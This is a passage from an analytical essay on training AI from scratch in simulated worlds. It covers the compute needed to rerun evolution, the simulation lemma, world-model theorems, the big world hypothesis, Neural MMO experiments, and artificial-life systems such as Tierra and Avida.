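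Divided among the worms, it comes to only 4,000 each. A more generous 10¹¹ per worm would raise the total to 10⁴⁸ operations, ten million times Cotra's figure. The commenter who did this calculation doubted that the worms mattered much, but they account for most of the computation in Cotra's estimate. An estimate that leaves out the worms' environment should presumably leave out their neurons too, and the remaining environment would then probably make up a larger share of a smaller total.

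Other readers raised practical difficulties. Animals and objects cross from one plot to the next, and when many agents change the same world, the work is harder to divide among machines. One reader pointed out that simple organisms solve many of their problems without neurons, for example with their immune systems. If that problem-solving contributed to intelligence, the simulation has to include it too.

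Shulman and Bostrom agreed that a physically realistic world would take far more computation than a toy one, and that simulating one exactly, particle by particle, is infeasible. But they doubted that a copy of nature is the best place to evolve intelligence. Much of natural selection was for other things, such as success in the contest between parasites and immune systems. A designer could build an environment that rewards abstract reasoning over quick reflexes. They thought such improvements might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and admitted that they had no good way to tell which. Achieving this reduction depends on knowing which environments reward reasoning, and Ngo warned that researchers have repeatedly been wrong about that.

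They also considered giving simulated minds robot bodies, so that the real world would supply the physics instead of a simulation. But robots of ordinary size, working in real time, might need millions of years to repeat the important steps.

### How much the ratio matters

The table shows how much computation a rerun of evolution would need if simulating the environment took as much as simulating the brains, a thousand times as much, or a million times as much. Developers seldom publish the size of their largest training runs, so the comparison uses a generous guess of 10²⁸ operations.

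| Cost of environment ÷ cost of brains | Total operations | Multiple of a 10²⁸ run | Doublings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10⁴¹ | 2 × 10¹³ | 44 |
| 1,000 | 10⁴⁴ | 10¹⁶ | 53 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁴⁷ | 10¹⁹ | 63 |

The brains alone would need 43 doublings, so rerunning evolution is out of reach even if the environment takes no compute. We can infer little from this about learning from scratch in general, because nobody intends to train an AI system by rerunning evolution.

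The ratio matters more when the total amount of computation is fixed. If the environment uses r times as much computation as the agents, the agents get 1/(1 + r) of the total. Out of 10²⁸ operations, they get half when r is 1, about 10²⁵ when r is 1,000, and about 10²² when r is a million, which is roughly a thirtieth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. A very detailed world would therefore leave only enough computation for a small agent or a short training run.

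All of this computing is for detail. Variety need not add to it, since an hour in each of a thousand different games takes about as much computing as a thousand hours in one similar game. Inventing the games does take extra work, which a count of operations leaves out. Someone with a fixed budget therefore has good reason to choose many crude worlds over one accurate one, if the crudeness does little harm.

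### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning that goes back to work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, puts an upper bound on this harm. Suppose a simulator has the same states, actions and rewards as the real world, but slightly wrong probabilities for what happens next. The size of the error, ε, is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probability of any next-step event in the simulator and its probability in the real world. If a real door sticks on 10% of attempts and a simulated one on 12%, ε is 0.02.

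Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, let γ be the discount factor, and let V be the return that a policy earns on average. If the mistake is at most ε in every state and for every action, then for any policy

|V(real) − V(simulated)| ≤ γε / (1 − γ)².

At each step, there is a chance of at most ε that the real outcome differs from the simulated one. At worst, the agent then loses all of its future reward, which can't exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). This risk recurs at every step, and adding up the discounted steps gives another factor of γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying the three together gives the bound.

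The largest possible return is 1/(1 − γ), so as a share of it the bound is γε/(1 − γ). For a simulator that is wrong by one part in a thousand, this comes to:

- 0.9% when γ = 0.9 and the agent looks about 10 steps ahead
- 9.9% when γ = 0.99 and it looks about 100 steps ahead
- 99.9% when γ = 0.999 and it looks about 1,000 steps ahead.

The guarantee is worthless at a thousand steps, since it allows a policy to be nearly perfect in the simulator and useless outside it. A game of Dota involves some 20,000 decisions, and keeping the bound near 1% over that many steps would require an ε of about one in two million. The bound doubles if we compare the policy that is best in the simulator with the one that is best in reality, because the first may score too high in the simulator and the second too low.

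### Why the real loss may be much smaller

The lemma overstates even the worst-case loss, because it counts a new disaster at every step, though an agent that has already lost everything can't lose it again. If we count only the first disaster, the share becomes γε/(1 − γ + γε). This barely changes the two smaller figures but lowers the largest from 99.9% to 50%.

The agent can also recover from most mistakes. If a door sticks unexpectedly, it takes another corridor and loses perhaps ten steps' reward. If no single surprise makes the agent lose more than that, its total loss is at most about 10ε, or 1% in our example, however far ahead it looks. The hundredfold difference comes entirely from whether the agent can recover. A simulator for teaching a robot to cross a room can therefore be much cruder than one for teaching it to cross a rope bridge.

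Total variation also doesn't reflect what a mistake is about. A simulator that always puts leaves in the wrong places may have an ε of 1, the largest possible value, without harming an agent that has no use for leaves. A simulator that puts every ball very slightly out of place may also have an ε of 1 and do no harm. Christiano's view that crude physics is good enough amounts to a bet that most of a simulator's mistakes are like these.

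Training increases the risk from a simulator's errors, because an agent looks for whatever earns reward and some of the best opportunities may come from those errors. If doors vanish when touched, the agent learns to run straight at them, so it regularly uses a fault it might rarely have met by chance. Robotics researchers vary the simulator's physics during training partly to stop an agent from relying on any one error.

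The lemma also assumes that the simulator and the world contain the same states. It covers a simulator in which fire spreads too slowly, but if the simulator has no fire at all, the bound is useless once a fire starts in the world. Many doubts about hand-built worlds concern such omissions.

### What an agent with many goals must know

An agent with a single task can ignore most of its surroundings, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that the policy of an agent that succeeds at many tasks must contain an accurate model of its environment, even if nobody designed the agent to have one.

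The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the rules never change. The agent sees the complete state and always has at least two actions. Its goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. One example is a maintenance robot that must either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer. The agent counts as competent if, on every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

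Anyone who can question such an agent's policy can estimate the probability P of every transition in the environment. The estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The method resembles offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a door opens on an unknown share of pushes. We let the agent choose between two goals, that the door opens at most 30 times in 100 pushes or that it opens more than 30 times. A competent agent will choose the more likely one. If we change the 30 to other numbers and see where its choice switches, we learn roughly how often the door opens.

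For a door that opens half the time and an agent with a δ of 0.1 that can handle 101 sub-goals in a row, the formula puts the estimate within 0.075 of the truth. To guarantee an error of 0.001, the level used for the simulation lemma above, the agent would have to handle more than half a million sub-goals. The error shrinks faster for agents that almost never fail. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with its next step need not have learned any of these probabilities. Their bound allows even long-sighted agents to be ignorant of very rare events.

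They tested the method on a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents did not meet the assumptions, because each failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

#### What follows for simulators

If an agent trains only in a simulator and its policy is competent both there and in the real world, the theorem implies that the simulator can't be far from reality. The estimate P̂ depends only on the policy, so the same estimate has to be nearly right for both.

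Suppose the door opens half the time in the simulator and 80% of the time in reality, and the agent has no other way to tell which world it is in. With the same n and δ as before, the two margins of error are 0.075 and 0.060. They add up to 0.135, which is less than the gap of 0.3 between the two probabilities, so no policy can be competent in both worlds. A good memory doesn't help, because the agent has to choose between the bets before it has seen the door. Letting the agent try the door a few dozen times first would help.

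This weakens the point about leaves, because a mistake about leaves is harmless to an agent that ignores them, but an agent that must achieve any goal we give it will eventually get one that involves leaves. The more general the agent, the fewer of the simulator's mistakes are harmless. But the theorem's standard is so strict that no human meets it. An agent can be generally competent in the ordinary sense and still be ignorant of many things, provided it can find them out.

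#### Many goals or many worlds?

Richens and colleagues suggest that we may not need theories that trace our abilities to particular evolutionary pressures, such as complex social life or uncertain food supplies. They reason that simple navigation goals in a world with one agent already require a model that could support a wide range of abilities. If so, a designer could get a good deal of variety from one world by changing the goals. But the theorem describes agents that are already competent. It leaves open whether training would produce one, which was Ngo's worry about hard paths.

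Varying an agent's environment teaches it something that new goals alone do not. Richens and Everitt (2024) had earlier proved that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. Succeeding at many goals in one environment requires less knowledge. Suppose that the red doors are locked in every training maze, and that the agent can neither paint nor lock a door. It can reach any goal in these mazes by knowing only that red and locked go together, without knowing whether a caretaker paints the locked doors red or a mechanism locks whatever is red. It would need to know this to predict which doors are locked in a building where somebody has repainted them at random.

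### The big world hypothesis

Richens and colleagues assume a finite world that the agent can see in full. By contrast, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton (2024) argue in *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* that in many learning problems the world is many orders of magnitude larger than the agent. The agent can't observe the whole state of such a world or store the best action for every situation, so it has to rely on approximations.

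An agent in this position can gain by continuing to learn even if the world never changes. For example, an agent might move through a building of 1,000 rooms, each with its own peculiarities, with enough memory for ten. If it stops learning after training, it will know its current room 1% of the time. If it instead keeps learning, spending 200 steps in each room and using the first ten to learn the room and overwrite an old one, it will know its current room 95% of the time with the same amount of memory.

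Javed and Sutton doubt that the problem will disappear as computers become more powerful, because the world contains other computers and becomes more complicated as they improve.

Lewandowski and colleagues (2025) made the idea more exact in *The World Is Bigger!*. Earlier formal versions imposed a limit on the agent's memory or computing power from outside. In theirs, the agent is a program running inside a universal computer, a machine that can run any program, and the rest of that machine is its environment. They proved that any such agent is equivalent to one that faces infinitely many states and sees them only in part, so enlarging the agent never removes the limit.

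They also proposed a measure, interactivity, of how well an agent keeps adapting by learning to make new predictions. In their experiments, ordinary deep networks struggled to sustain interactivity. Simpler networks, without the nonlinear steps that give deep learning most of its power, sustained more of it as they grew. The proof doesn't establish how much a frozen policy would lose on a particular task, and the loss may be small for a warehouse robot. But if the hypothesis holds for general competence, no amount of simulated training can produce a finished policy, and the agent must keep learning after deployment.

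Richens and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own theorem. Where nobody can learn a good model of a domain in advance, they expect that an agent will have to do some learning on the spot, at the speed at which the world responds. The shortage of real experience that made simulation attractive then returns. It is less serious for an agent that learns quickly, as Clune's second pillar requires. The agent may not have to change its parameters, because it can also adapt through its memory of what has happened so far, until that memory is full.

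The simulator's task is then to produce a good learner. An agent that has mastered its whole training world has nothing left to learn there. To teach lasting habits of learning, a world must contain more than the agent can hold in memory, which is much easier to achieve than matching the real world. For an agent that can remember ten rooms, a building of 1,000 would do, as long as the rooms differ in ways worth learning.

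## Neural MMO: a simulated world with many learning agents

Neural MMO has roughly what Christiano's argument requires, a large population of learning agents and physics crude enough to run on a desktop computer. Joseph Suarez started the project as a student and built the first public version at OpenAI, which released it in 2019. Shah guessed that same year that the game was nowhere near complex enough. It has grown a good deal since, so a fair test of the guess has to include the later versions.

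### Why an online role-playing game?

In a massively multiplayer online game, or MMO, such as RuneScape or World of Warcraft, thousands of people share one persistent world, where they gather materials, fight, trade and slowly improve their characters. In *Neural MMO*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) chose this genre because the complex games that researchers used for training, such as Dota, had few players and short rounds. Some simulators held as many as a million agents, but they were much simpler. OpenAI described existing environments in its announcement as "either complex but too narrow or open-ended but too simple".

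Neural MMO was also meant to be persistent, meaning that the world never resets and new agents have to cope with whatever others have done to it. In practice, most later experiments ended the world after 1,024 steps, about ten minutes of play.

Suarez (2024) gives a motive similar to Shah's in his doctoral thesis, *Neural MMO*. He realised in 2017 that even mundane human tasks serve many connected long-term goals, and concluded that no agent can learn to reason about such goals in a world that doesn't require it. No amount of training on Atari games would therefore produce general intelligence. Researchers couldn't even use Atari games to test whether their methods can learn theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, because the games don't require it. MMOs seemed to require much more, and their designers had made them efficient enough for 1990s computers to simulate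 whole cities of players.

The 2019 paper ruled out simulating physics exactly because it would take too much computation. It left open what the simplest sufficient world would be, and did not claim that an MMO was that world.

### One tick of the 2022 competition

The game advances in ticks, each equal to 0.6 seconds of play. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (Liu, Suarez and colleagues, 2023) describes the version that entrants faced. At the start of a match, an algorithm generates a map of 128 by 128 tiles. Sixteen teams of eight agents appear around the map's edges, and each agent starts with 100 points each of health, food and water.

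Suppose that one of the agents is an archer, and that the match has reached tick 300. The next tick goes like this:

1. The archer receives lists of numbers that describe the terrain in view, some of the enemies, all of its teammates, its own equipment and the goods on the market.
2. Its policy decides whether to step onto a neighbouring tile, whom to attack and in which style. It can also use one of the 12 items it can carry, offer an item for sale at a price of its choice, buy one from the market, and send a signal with one of 128 values.
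3. The game moves the agents, works out the damage, completes any sales and lowers everyone's food and water.

Agents restore their food by walking through foliage. They can attack in three styles. Melee beats archery, archery beats magic and magic beats melee, with the stronger style doing 1.5 times the damage.

Agents can train eight skills, three for fighting and five for gathering. A higher level in a skill lets an agent use better equipment. Agents get ammunition for archers from trees, for swordsmen from ore and for magicians from crystals. They get gold and the better items mostly by defeating computer-controlled characters, the strongest of which carry the best items. An agent that has found a good sword but fights with a bow can sell the sword and buy armour.

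From tick 240, a fog closes in from the edges of the map by one tile every 16 ticks, injuring anyone caught in it. By tick 1,024 it would have advanced 49 of the 64 tiles between the edge and the centre, so the surviving teams have to meet. A team earns half a point for each opponent it finishes off. The team that survives longest gets ten points, the next gets six, and the bottom eight get none.

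### What the 2019 experiments found

The game Shah judged was much simpler. It had six kinds of tile and no skills, equipment or trade. An agent could move and attack in one of three styles. It received a reward of 1 for every tick it stayed alive.

Neural MMO was interesting because crowding forced agents to search for food. An agent used one unit of food per tick and gained five by stepping on a forest tile. This left the tile bare, with a 2.5% chance of growing back on each tick, so regrowth took 40 ticks on average. A tile could therefore supply at most an eighth of what one agent ate. A lone agent with eight forest tiles nearby could live indefinitely, but 128 agents needed more than 1,000 tiles between them.

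Suarez and colleagues grouped the agents into species. Members of a species shared one neural network, and each species' network learned independently. In the main experiment, they trained populations of up to 16, 32, 64 and 128 agents, made up of one, two, four and eight species, in 100 worlds at a time. Each species trained on the same number of lifetimes.

The populations were hard to compare because an agent's lifespan depends on its neighbours. An excellent forager among other excellent foragers may starve sooner than a poor one in an empty world. The team borrowed a solution from commercial MMOs, whose operators sometimes merge two servers' players. They put two trained populations into the same world, fixed the total number of agents, and compared how long each population's agents lived. Agents trained in the larger population always lived longer, whatever the size of the merged world.

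This supports Christiano, since the rules were the same for every agent and only the other agents around it differed. But the number of agents and the number of species rose together, so the tournament results don't show which increase helped.

The team then varied the number of agents and the number of species separately on one fixed map. With more agents alive at once, the population covered more of the map, because agents spread out to avoid competition. When there was only one species, its agents tended to follow one long path inland, whereas with eight, each species kept to its own region and went less far inland. Suarez and colleagues call this niche formation and suggest that each species had to find "a single advantageous skill or trick". But their evidence is maps of where the agents went, which show that the species occupied different places, not that they learned different skills.

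Population size also had less effect on exploration when the maps were generated at random. Populations of 8, 32 and 128 agents all explored well, though the larger ones still won the tournaments. Changing the terrain was apparently about as effective as competition at teaching the agents to explore, which fits Clune's view that the non-living world has to vary too.

Suarez and colleagues called competition "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum", and compared jungles, which have many species, with deserts and mountain peaks, which have few. They did not claim that competition was enough, which put them closer to Shah than to Christiano.

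### Bigger worlds and more maps

By 2021 the game also had skills that improved with practice, computer-controlled characters and armour. In *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2021) trained agents whose only reward was a penalty for dying. The agents first learned to forage and explore, then to fight one another, and finally to pick out the characters that don't fight back, which drop armour when killed. This progression is the best evidence from Neural MMO that competition leads agents to discover the possibilities in a world.

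The team repeated the experiment on maps with 64 times the area, with up to 1,024 agents instead of 256 and matches eight times as long. The agents ventured further inland but learned the same three things: exploring, foraging and fighting. Training was also less stable, and the policies got worse if it went on too long.

They did a second experiment on the number of maps. The table gives the agents' average lifetime in ticks.

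| Maps in training | Lifetime on those maps | Lifetime on new maps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.1 | 52.7 |
| 32 | 61.9 | 61.6 |
| 256 | 62.7 | 61.9 |
| 16,384 | 52.3 | 53.3 |

Agents trained on only one map lived 13 ticks less on new maps than on the familiar one. Training on 32 maps almost eliminated the difference, whereas some of the arcade games in the earlier benchmark needed 10,000 levels. This is partly because agents start all around the edge, which gives each map about 32 distinct starting views and the set about 1,000. But the result also suggests that the maps differ little in ways that affect survival, so a generator that can produce millions of them adds little variety. However, agents trained on 16,384 maps defeated computer-controlled characters for equipment three times as often as those trained on 32. The additional maps may or may not be the reason, since the team did not hold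 training time equal.

Cooperation hardly developed. The researchers put 128 agents into teams of four with shared rewards. The agents learned nothing significant until they could no longer attack teammates and were also rewarded for attacking opponents. Even then, they only learned to split into pairs and fight other pairs.

These networks were small, and hand-written programs still beat them. A scripted forager lived for 252 ticks on the small maps and 3,224 on the large ones, while a trained forager lived for 132 and 356. The trained agents therefore still had much to learn, even in this version of the game.

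### What the 2022 entrants managed

The 2022 competition drew about 500 participants and 1,651 submissions. In the first stage, each submitted team played ten matches against 15 scripted teams, and 22 entrants won all ten. In the second stage, the opponents were neural networks that the organisers had trained, and only three entrants won every match. Some entries that did well against the scripts did badly against the networks because they had adapted too closely to their first opponents.

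Liu and colleagues found that hand-written policies were quick to develop but fell behind learned ones by the end. Most entrants played cautiously to secure the ten points for surviving longest. The winner, who entered as realikun, saw that fighting was unavoidable late in the match and trained agents to fight and grow strong early, and these agents came first in every track.

The agents also traded, in ways that surprised the organisers. They generally asked more for higher-level weapons, and sometimes lowered the price of top-level goods that would otherwise not sell. The game's design helped produce this behaviour. Agents can carry only 12 items and must clear space for better ones, and the game already had a market with a currency and a list of prices, so they only had to learn to use it.

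Suárez, Isola and colleagues (2023) reviewed the competition a year later in *Neural MMO 2.0*. They conceded that even the best entries had not learned to use all of the game's systems and that team members specialised little. They blamed the goal of survival, which they said is so broad that one dominant strategy always emerges and the rest of the game goes unused. If that is right, adding more items and professions would not have helped, because the agents already had more than they needed to win.

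### Tasks and minigames

Version 2.0 therefore let researchers set other goals. Each task is a short program that reads the game state and returns a number between 0 and 1. One built-in task requires a given number of agents to each wear a hat, a top and a bottom of a certain level and carry a matching weapon and ammunition. Agents can receive partial reward for partial progress, which makes long tasks easier to learn.

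The 2023 competition trained agents on 1,298 tasks and tested them on 63 held-out ones, with new maps and new opponents. The winning entry completed four times as many tasks as the organisers' baseline, according to Suarez. This does test generalisation, but many of the held-out tasks are similar. By a count of the published list, 44 of the 63 are about gathering, consuming or equipping items. In 28 of those, the agent must equip one of 14 items, with one task per item for level one or above and another for level three or above. An agent that has learned to obtain and equip a hat has learned most of what it needs to do the same with gloves.

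In *Massively Multiagent Minigames for Training Generalist Agents*, Choe, Sullivan and Suárez (2024) went further and changed the rules. Their Meta MMO is a set of minigames made by switching parts of Neural MMO on or off. In one, a team loses as soon as its leader dies; in another, agents race to the centre of the map; in a third, teams fight over a single tile. They compared specialist networks, each trained on one minigame for about 100 million steps, with two generalists, each trained on several for 400 million. One generalist trained on three versions of the full game and the other on five simplified minigames.

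After the same amount of practice at a minigame, the generalists played it at least as well as the specialists. In six of the eight comparisons they did better, sometimes with less practice, so what they learned in one minigame helped in others. One generalist also adjusted to the rules, spreading its teams out to forage when agents needed food and keeping them in tight formation when they didn't.

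Choe and colleagues had expected one network to master only one minigame and were surprised that the method worked at all. But the minigames share the form of their observations and the basics of play, so they are much more alike than two unrelated games would be, and the researchers said they could not judge how impressive the result was. The generalists also played only minigames they had trained on. On the 63 held-out tasks from 2023, the best network completed fewer than 16% when playing against other trained agents.

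The task agents did not strictly learn from scratch either. To tell an agent which task it had, the researchers fed the task's code to a pretrained language model and gave the agent a 16-number summary of the model's output. This is a small amount of help, but it means some knowledge of how tasks relate came from human text.

### Ninety-five billion steps

Version 2.0 can simulate about 3,000 agent-steps per second on one processor core. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a core running all year would produce

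3,000 × 3.16 × 10⁷ ≈ 9.5 × 10¹⁰ agent-steps.

At 0.6 seconds per step, this is about 1,800 years of play. (Suárez and colleagues state that one core runs at 5,000 times real time per agent, but their figures work out to 1,800 times.) If we count each agent's life separately, 25 cores could produce 45,000 years of experience within a year, which matches OpenAI Five's total.

The figure covers only simulation, with agents acting at random. Learning takes more computation, but Choe and colleagues trained on the full game at 2,500 to 3,000 steps per second on a desktop computer that cost about $4,000. Neural MMO thus largely solves the problem of getting enough experience cheaply.

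Neural MMO produces large amounts of experience by repeating the same content. The game has 16 types of item, each in ten levels, which makes 160 combinations. If one core's yearly output were divided equally among them, each combination would get about 590 million steps. A thousand cores would give each combination a thousand times more steps, but would not add any new types of item. The extra steps would bring new maps, new opponents and new arrangements of the same things, and the tournaments showed that agents do learn something from these.

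The game has gained new kinds of things only when somebody programmed them. Suarez and his collaborators added the characters and armour in version 1.5, which took nearly two years to complete, and the present items, gathering professions and market in 2022. Version 2.0 made the simulation three times faster but added no new game mechanics. This history is evidence of how much work it takes to build variety. Seven years of work, much of it one person's, produced a game that is large by the standards of research but has less in it than a commercial MMO.

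Choe and colleagues point out that tasks and minigames are written in code, so a program could generate them endlessly. That would automate the choice of goals and settings, much as Clune proposes. A generator that used only the existing parts could create tasks from any combination of hats, fish and arrows, but it would reach the same limit later. To get past that limit, it would also have to write new mechanics.

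### Which limits the authors accept

The authors agree with some of the obvious criticisms, reject others and leave a few alone.

Suarez and colleagues accept that people design the rules, and don't see this as a flaw. They argued in 2019 that designing good rules is the whole purpose of game development, and that players then invent strategies the developers never imagined. Human players do, but they arrive with language, experience of the physical world and years of playing other games. It is much less clear that agents starting from random parameters would do the same.

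Suarez and colleagues (2021) reject the complaint that a grid of tiles is too simple, noting that RuneScape and other successful MMOs also divide their worlds into grids and merely smooth the animation. This is a fair reply about the rules of play, but the agents also receive the type of every tile and the health of every visible opponent directly as numbers, so they never have to learn to see or to recognise an object from an unfamiliar side.

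Agents in Neural MMO can't make new kinds of object, a limitation not mentioned in the three papers that discuss limitations (2021, 2023 and 2024). An agent can wield a pickaxe, sell it or drop it, but no action lets it combine two items into something the designers did not list. Ngo's complaint about objects in video games applies here, and this limitation seems more serious than the grid.

The largest gap in these papers is evidence of transfer beyond Neural MMO. Their tests changed the map, its size, the opponents, the task or the minigame, but all took place inside Neural MMO, and none measured whether an agent trained there would learn anything else faster. In the ethics section of the 2.0 paper, Suárez and colleagues wrote that the game's combat and trade are too far removed from real fighting and commerce for the platform to help develop systems for either. They were addressing misuse,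 not general competence, but such worlds can produce generally competent agents only if some of what the agents learn carries over.

### How far the evidence supports Shah

Shah was very probably right about the 2019 version. An agent could master it by learning to find food and water, keep its distance and strike first, and the rules rewarded no skill much beyond those. The later versions contain more, but the evidence from them is harder to interpret because the agents fail to use everything in them. Networks that complete fewer than 16% of their tasks still have more to learn, and the learning algorithm or too little training may be holding them back, rather than the world.

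Because of the same uncertainty, these results don't refute Christiano's view. He had in mind something like an evolving population of capable creatures. The 2019 networks had at most 100,000 parameters and the largest of Choe's had 3.3 million, both tiny by current standards, and 100 million steps is less than two years of one agent's play. A culture is very unlikely to arise under these conditions, however rich the world. In his thesis, Suarez reported that the project's largest discovery was how much standard methods could do with limited computing power. He also thought that reinforcement learning was not yet ready for worlds large enough to need several processor cores each.

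The experiments show that other agents help in the way the "magnifier" comparison suggests. The agents pushed one another to explore, fight and trade, all of which the designers had made possible. No reported experiment showed their interaction producing an ever-growing range of new skills while the rules stayed fixed. This is roughly what Shah would expect, though the runs were too small to rule out such growth.

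Researchers could afford to test this directly. They could train one agent from scratch in the full game and another, for the same number of steps, in a stripped-down version with few agents and no trade, then measure how quickly each learns an unrelated game. If the first agent learned much faster, and its lead grew with the size of the population, that would be strong evidence against Shah's view. It would also be strong evidence against that view if a population of much larger networks kept inventing strategies for many simulated years without anyone changing the game.

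## Other simulated populations: does complexity keep growing?

Neural MMO did not show whether interacting agents would keep producing new skills if left alone. Researchers in artificial life have been looking for this since about 1990. Many of their organisms are programs a few dozen instructions long, which reproduce so fast that one experiment can cover thousands of generations. These programs evolve but learn nothing during their lives, so they are a poor model of a reinforcement learner. They are still a fair test of Christiano's claim, which was about evolution.

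### Tierra

In Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, the world is a block of computer memory and the creatures are programs that copy themselves. Random bit flips mutate the programs. When the memory fills up, a routine called the reaper deletes old or defective programs. Nothing scores the creatures, but those that copy themselves faster leave more descendants.

Ray wrote the first creature himself. Of its 80 instructions, 48 do nothing when run. They come in groups of four that label twelve places in the program, such as its beginning, its end and its copying procedure (Ray, 1995). A creature finds its copying procedure by searching the nearby memory for the matching label. The search can continue past the creature's own last instruction, which made parasites possible. A parasite has lost its copying procedure and uses a neighbour's instead.

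Parasites are short, so they multiplied quickly until hosts became scarce, then declined, as predators do when prey runs out. Some hosts evolved immunity, and some parasites evolved a way round it. Hyper-parasites, which took processor time from parasites, also appeared. Ray also reports creatures that cooperated and others that cheated. All of these creatures descended from one that could only copy itself. Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that "creatures behave in ways that aren't programmed because they interact and influence each other".

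Nobody designed these relationships, so Tierra was an early success for the idea that other organisms supply complexity. But its creatures never evolved to do much. Copying is the only useful activity in Tierra, and shorter programs copy faster. The smallest creature in Messenger's account had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Much larger creatures also appeared, the largest with more than 23,000 instructions, but they soon died out.

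### Avida: a ladder of tasks, or parasites

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida in 1993. Its organisms can perform computational tasks as well as copy themselves. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, an organism that completes these tasks earns extra processor time and so reproduces faster. The researchers choose the tasks and the rewards.

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how a complicated ability evolves. The team rewarded organisms for performing any of nine logic functions on 32-bit strings. The hardest, EQU, outputs a 1 wherever two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's organisms have only one logic instruction, and EQU requires at least five uses of it in the right arrangement. The shortest EQU program the team could write had 19 instructions. Harder functions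 earned larger bonuses. The easiest doubled an organism's processor time, and EQU multiplied it by 32.

Each population started with 3,600 copies of an ancestor that could reproduce but perform none of the functions. After about 16,000 generations, 23 of 50 populations had evolved EQU, though rarely by a direct route. In one population, a mutation destroyed a simpler function and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. The next mutation produced EQU, and when the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared.

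The team then rewarded only EQU, and none of 50 populations evolved it, although they produced about 75% more genotypes. In this experiment, evolving EQU depended on rewards for a series of easier tasks, which people had designed.

Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, asked whether other organisms could replace the ladder. In their version of Avida, a host could live by performing any of the nine functions, and harder functions earned no extra reward. A parasite could infect a host only if they shared a function, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time. A host could therefore escape by switching to a function its parasites lacked.

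| Experiment | Reward for simpler functions | Parasites | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenski and colleagues | Smaller than for EQU | No | 23 of 50 |
| Lenski and colleagues | None | No | 0 of 50 |
| Zaman and colleagues | Same as for EQU | No | 0 of 50 |
| Zaman and colleagues | Same as for EQU | Yes | 17 of 50 |

The parasites had largely replaced the ladder, though Zaman's runs were five times as long as Lenski's. Zaman and colleagues found that individual parasites often performed four or five functions, including ones that hosts had already abandoned, so hosts could not keep escaping by switching back and forth between two easy functions. When the team removed this variety by keeping only one successful mutant at each round, the hosts became no more complex than hosts without parasites.

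They also tested whether it mattered that the parasites responded to the hosts. Some hosts faced a fixed set of parasites from the middle of an earlier run, and others faced a replay of how an earlier parasite population had changed. Both groups became more complex than hosts without parasites but, as Christiano would expect, less complex than hosts whose parasites evolved with them.

But the parasites could push hosts to evolve only the nine functions that people had put into the world, and none of these was harder than EQU. Parasites died out in 12 of the 50 populations, and in 11 of those the hosts had already evolved EQU or the next hardest function.

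### Measuring whether novelty continues

Deciding whether a population is still inventing anything is hard when its organisms are thousands of lines of mutated code. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, proposed to measure this with three statistics. Each kind of component i, such as a genotype, has a counter aᵢ that rises by one at every census in which that kind is present. The statistics are:

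- diversity D, the number of kinds present
- mean cumulative activity, Ā = (1/D) Σ aᵢ, which is high when kinds last a long time
- new activity, which measures how much the population gains from kinds that have just lasted long enough to look useful.

A useless kind can also last a long time by luck. To correct for this, the researchers run a "neutral shadow", a copy of the simulation in which selection is random, and discount any persistence that also appears there.

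Bedau and colleagues use these statistics to classify a population's adaptive activity as absent, bounded or unbounded. It is unbounded if useful new kinds keep arriving and diversity or mean activity keeps growing. If a world always contains 100 kinds of program, and each kind lasts 50 censuses before another replaces it, new kinds arrive forever. But diversity (D) stays at 100 and mean activity (Ā) at about 25, so the world's adaptive activity is classified as bounded.

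The fossil record passed the test. Bedau also applied the statistics to Tierra and to Echo, John Holland's model ecosystem, and neither showed unbounded dynamics, according to *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*. Geb, a two-dimensional world in which agents compete and mate, later passed, and its creator responded by looking for weaknesses in the test. Another researcher built a series of toy models until one passed, and found the result so underwhelming that he concluded there must be more to open-ended evolution.

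The statistics measure how many kinds there are and how long they last, but not what the organisms can do. A population that kept evolving new mating signals might pass the test without gaining any new skills. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) defends the test as the best available but notes that it can't show whether new traits build on earlier ones. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) argues that no single simple test exists, because there are several kinds of open-endedness.

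For learning from scratch, the growth that matters is in what agents can do, and the evidence for it is weaker. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) reports that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau of complexity. Geb's result supports Christiano's view only if Geb's novelty would eventually include new abilities, which the test did not measure.

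### Replicators from random programs

Tierra and Avida both start from an ancestor that a person wrote. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started instead from a "primordial soup" of about 131,000 random programs, each 64 bytes long, in a language with ten instructions. At each step they joined two programs end to end, ran the result and split it back in two. The programs could overwrite themselves and each other, and received no rewards.

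In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. Lucky starting conditions explain few of these cases, since only three of 1,000 short runs showed a takeover within 128 rounds. Random mutations weren't necessary either. When there were no mutations and the order of pairings was fixed, about half the runs still produced self-copying programs, which arose because programs modified one another.

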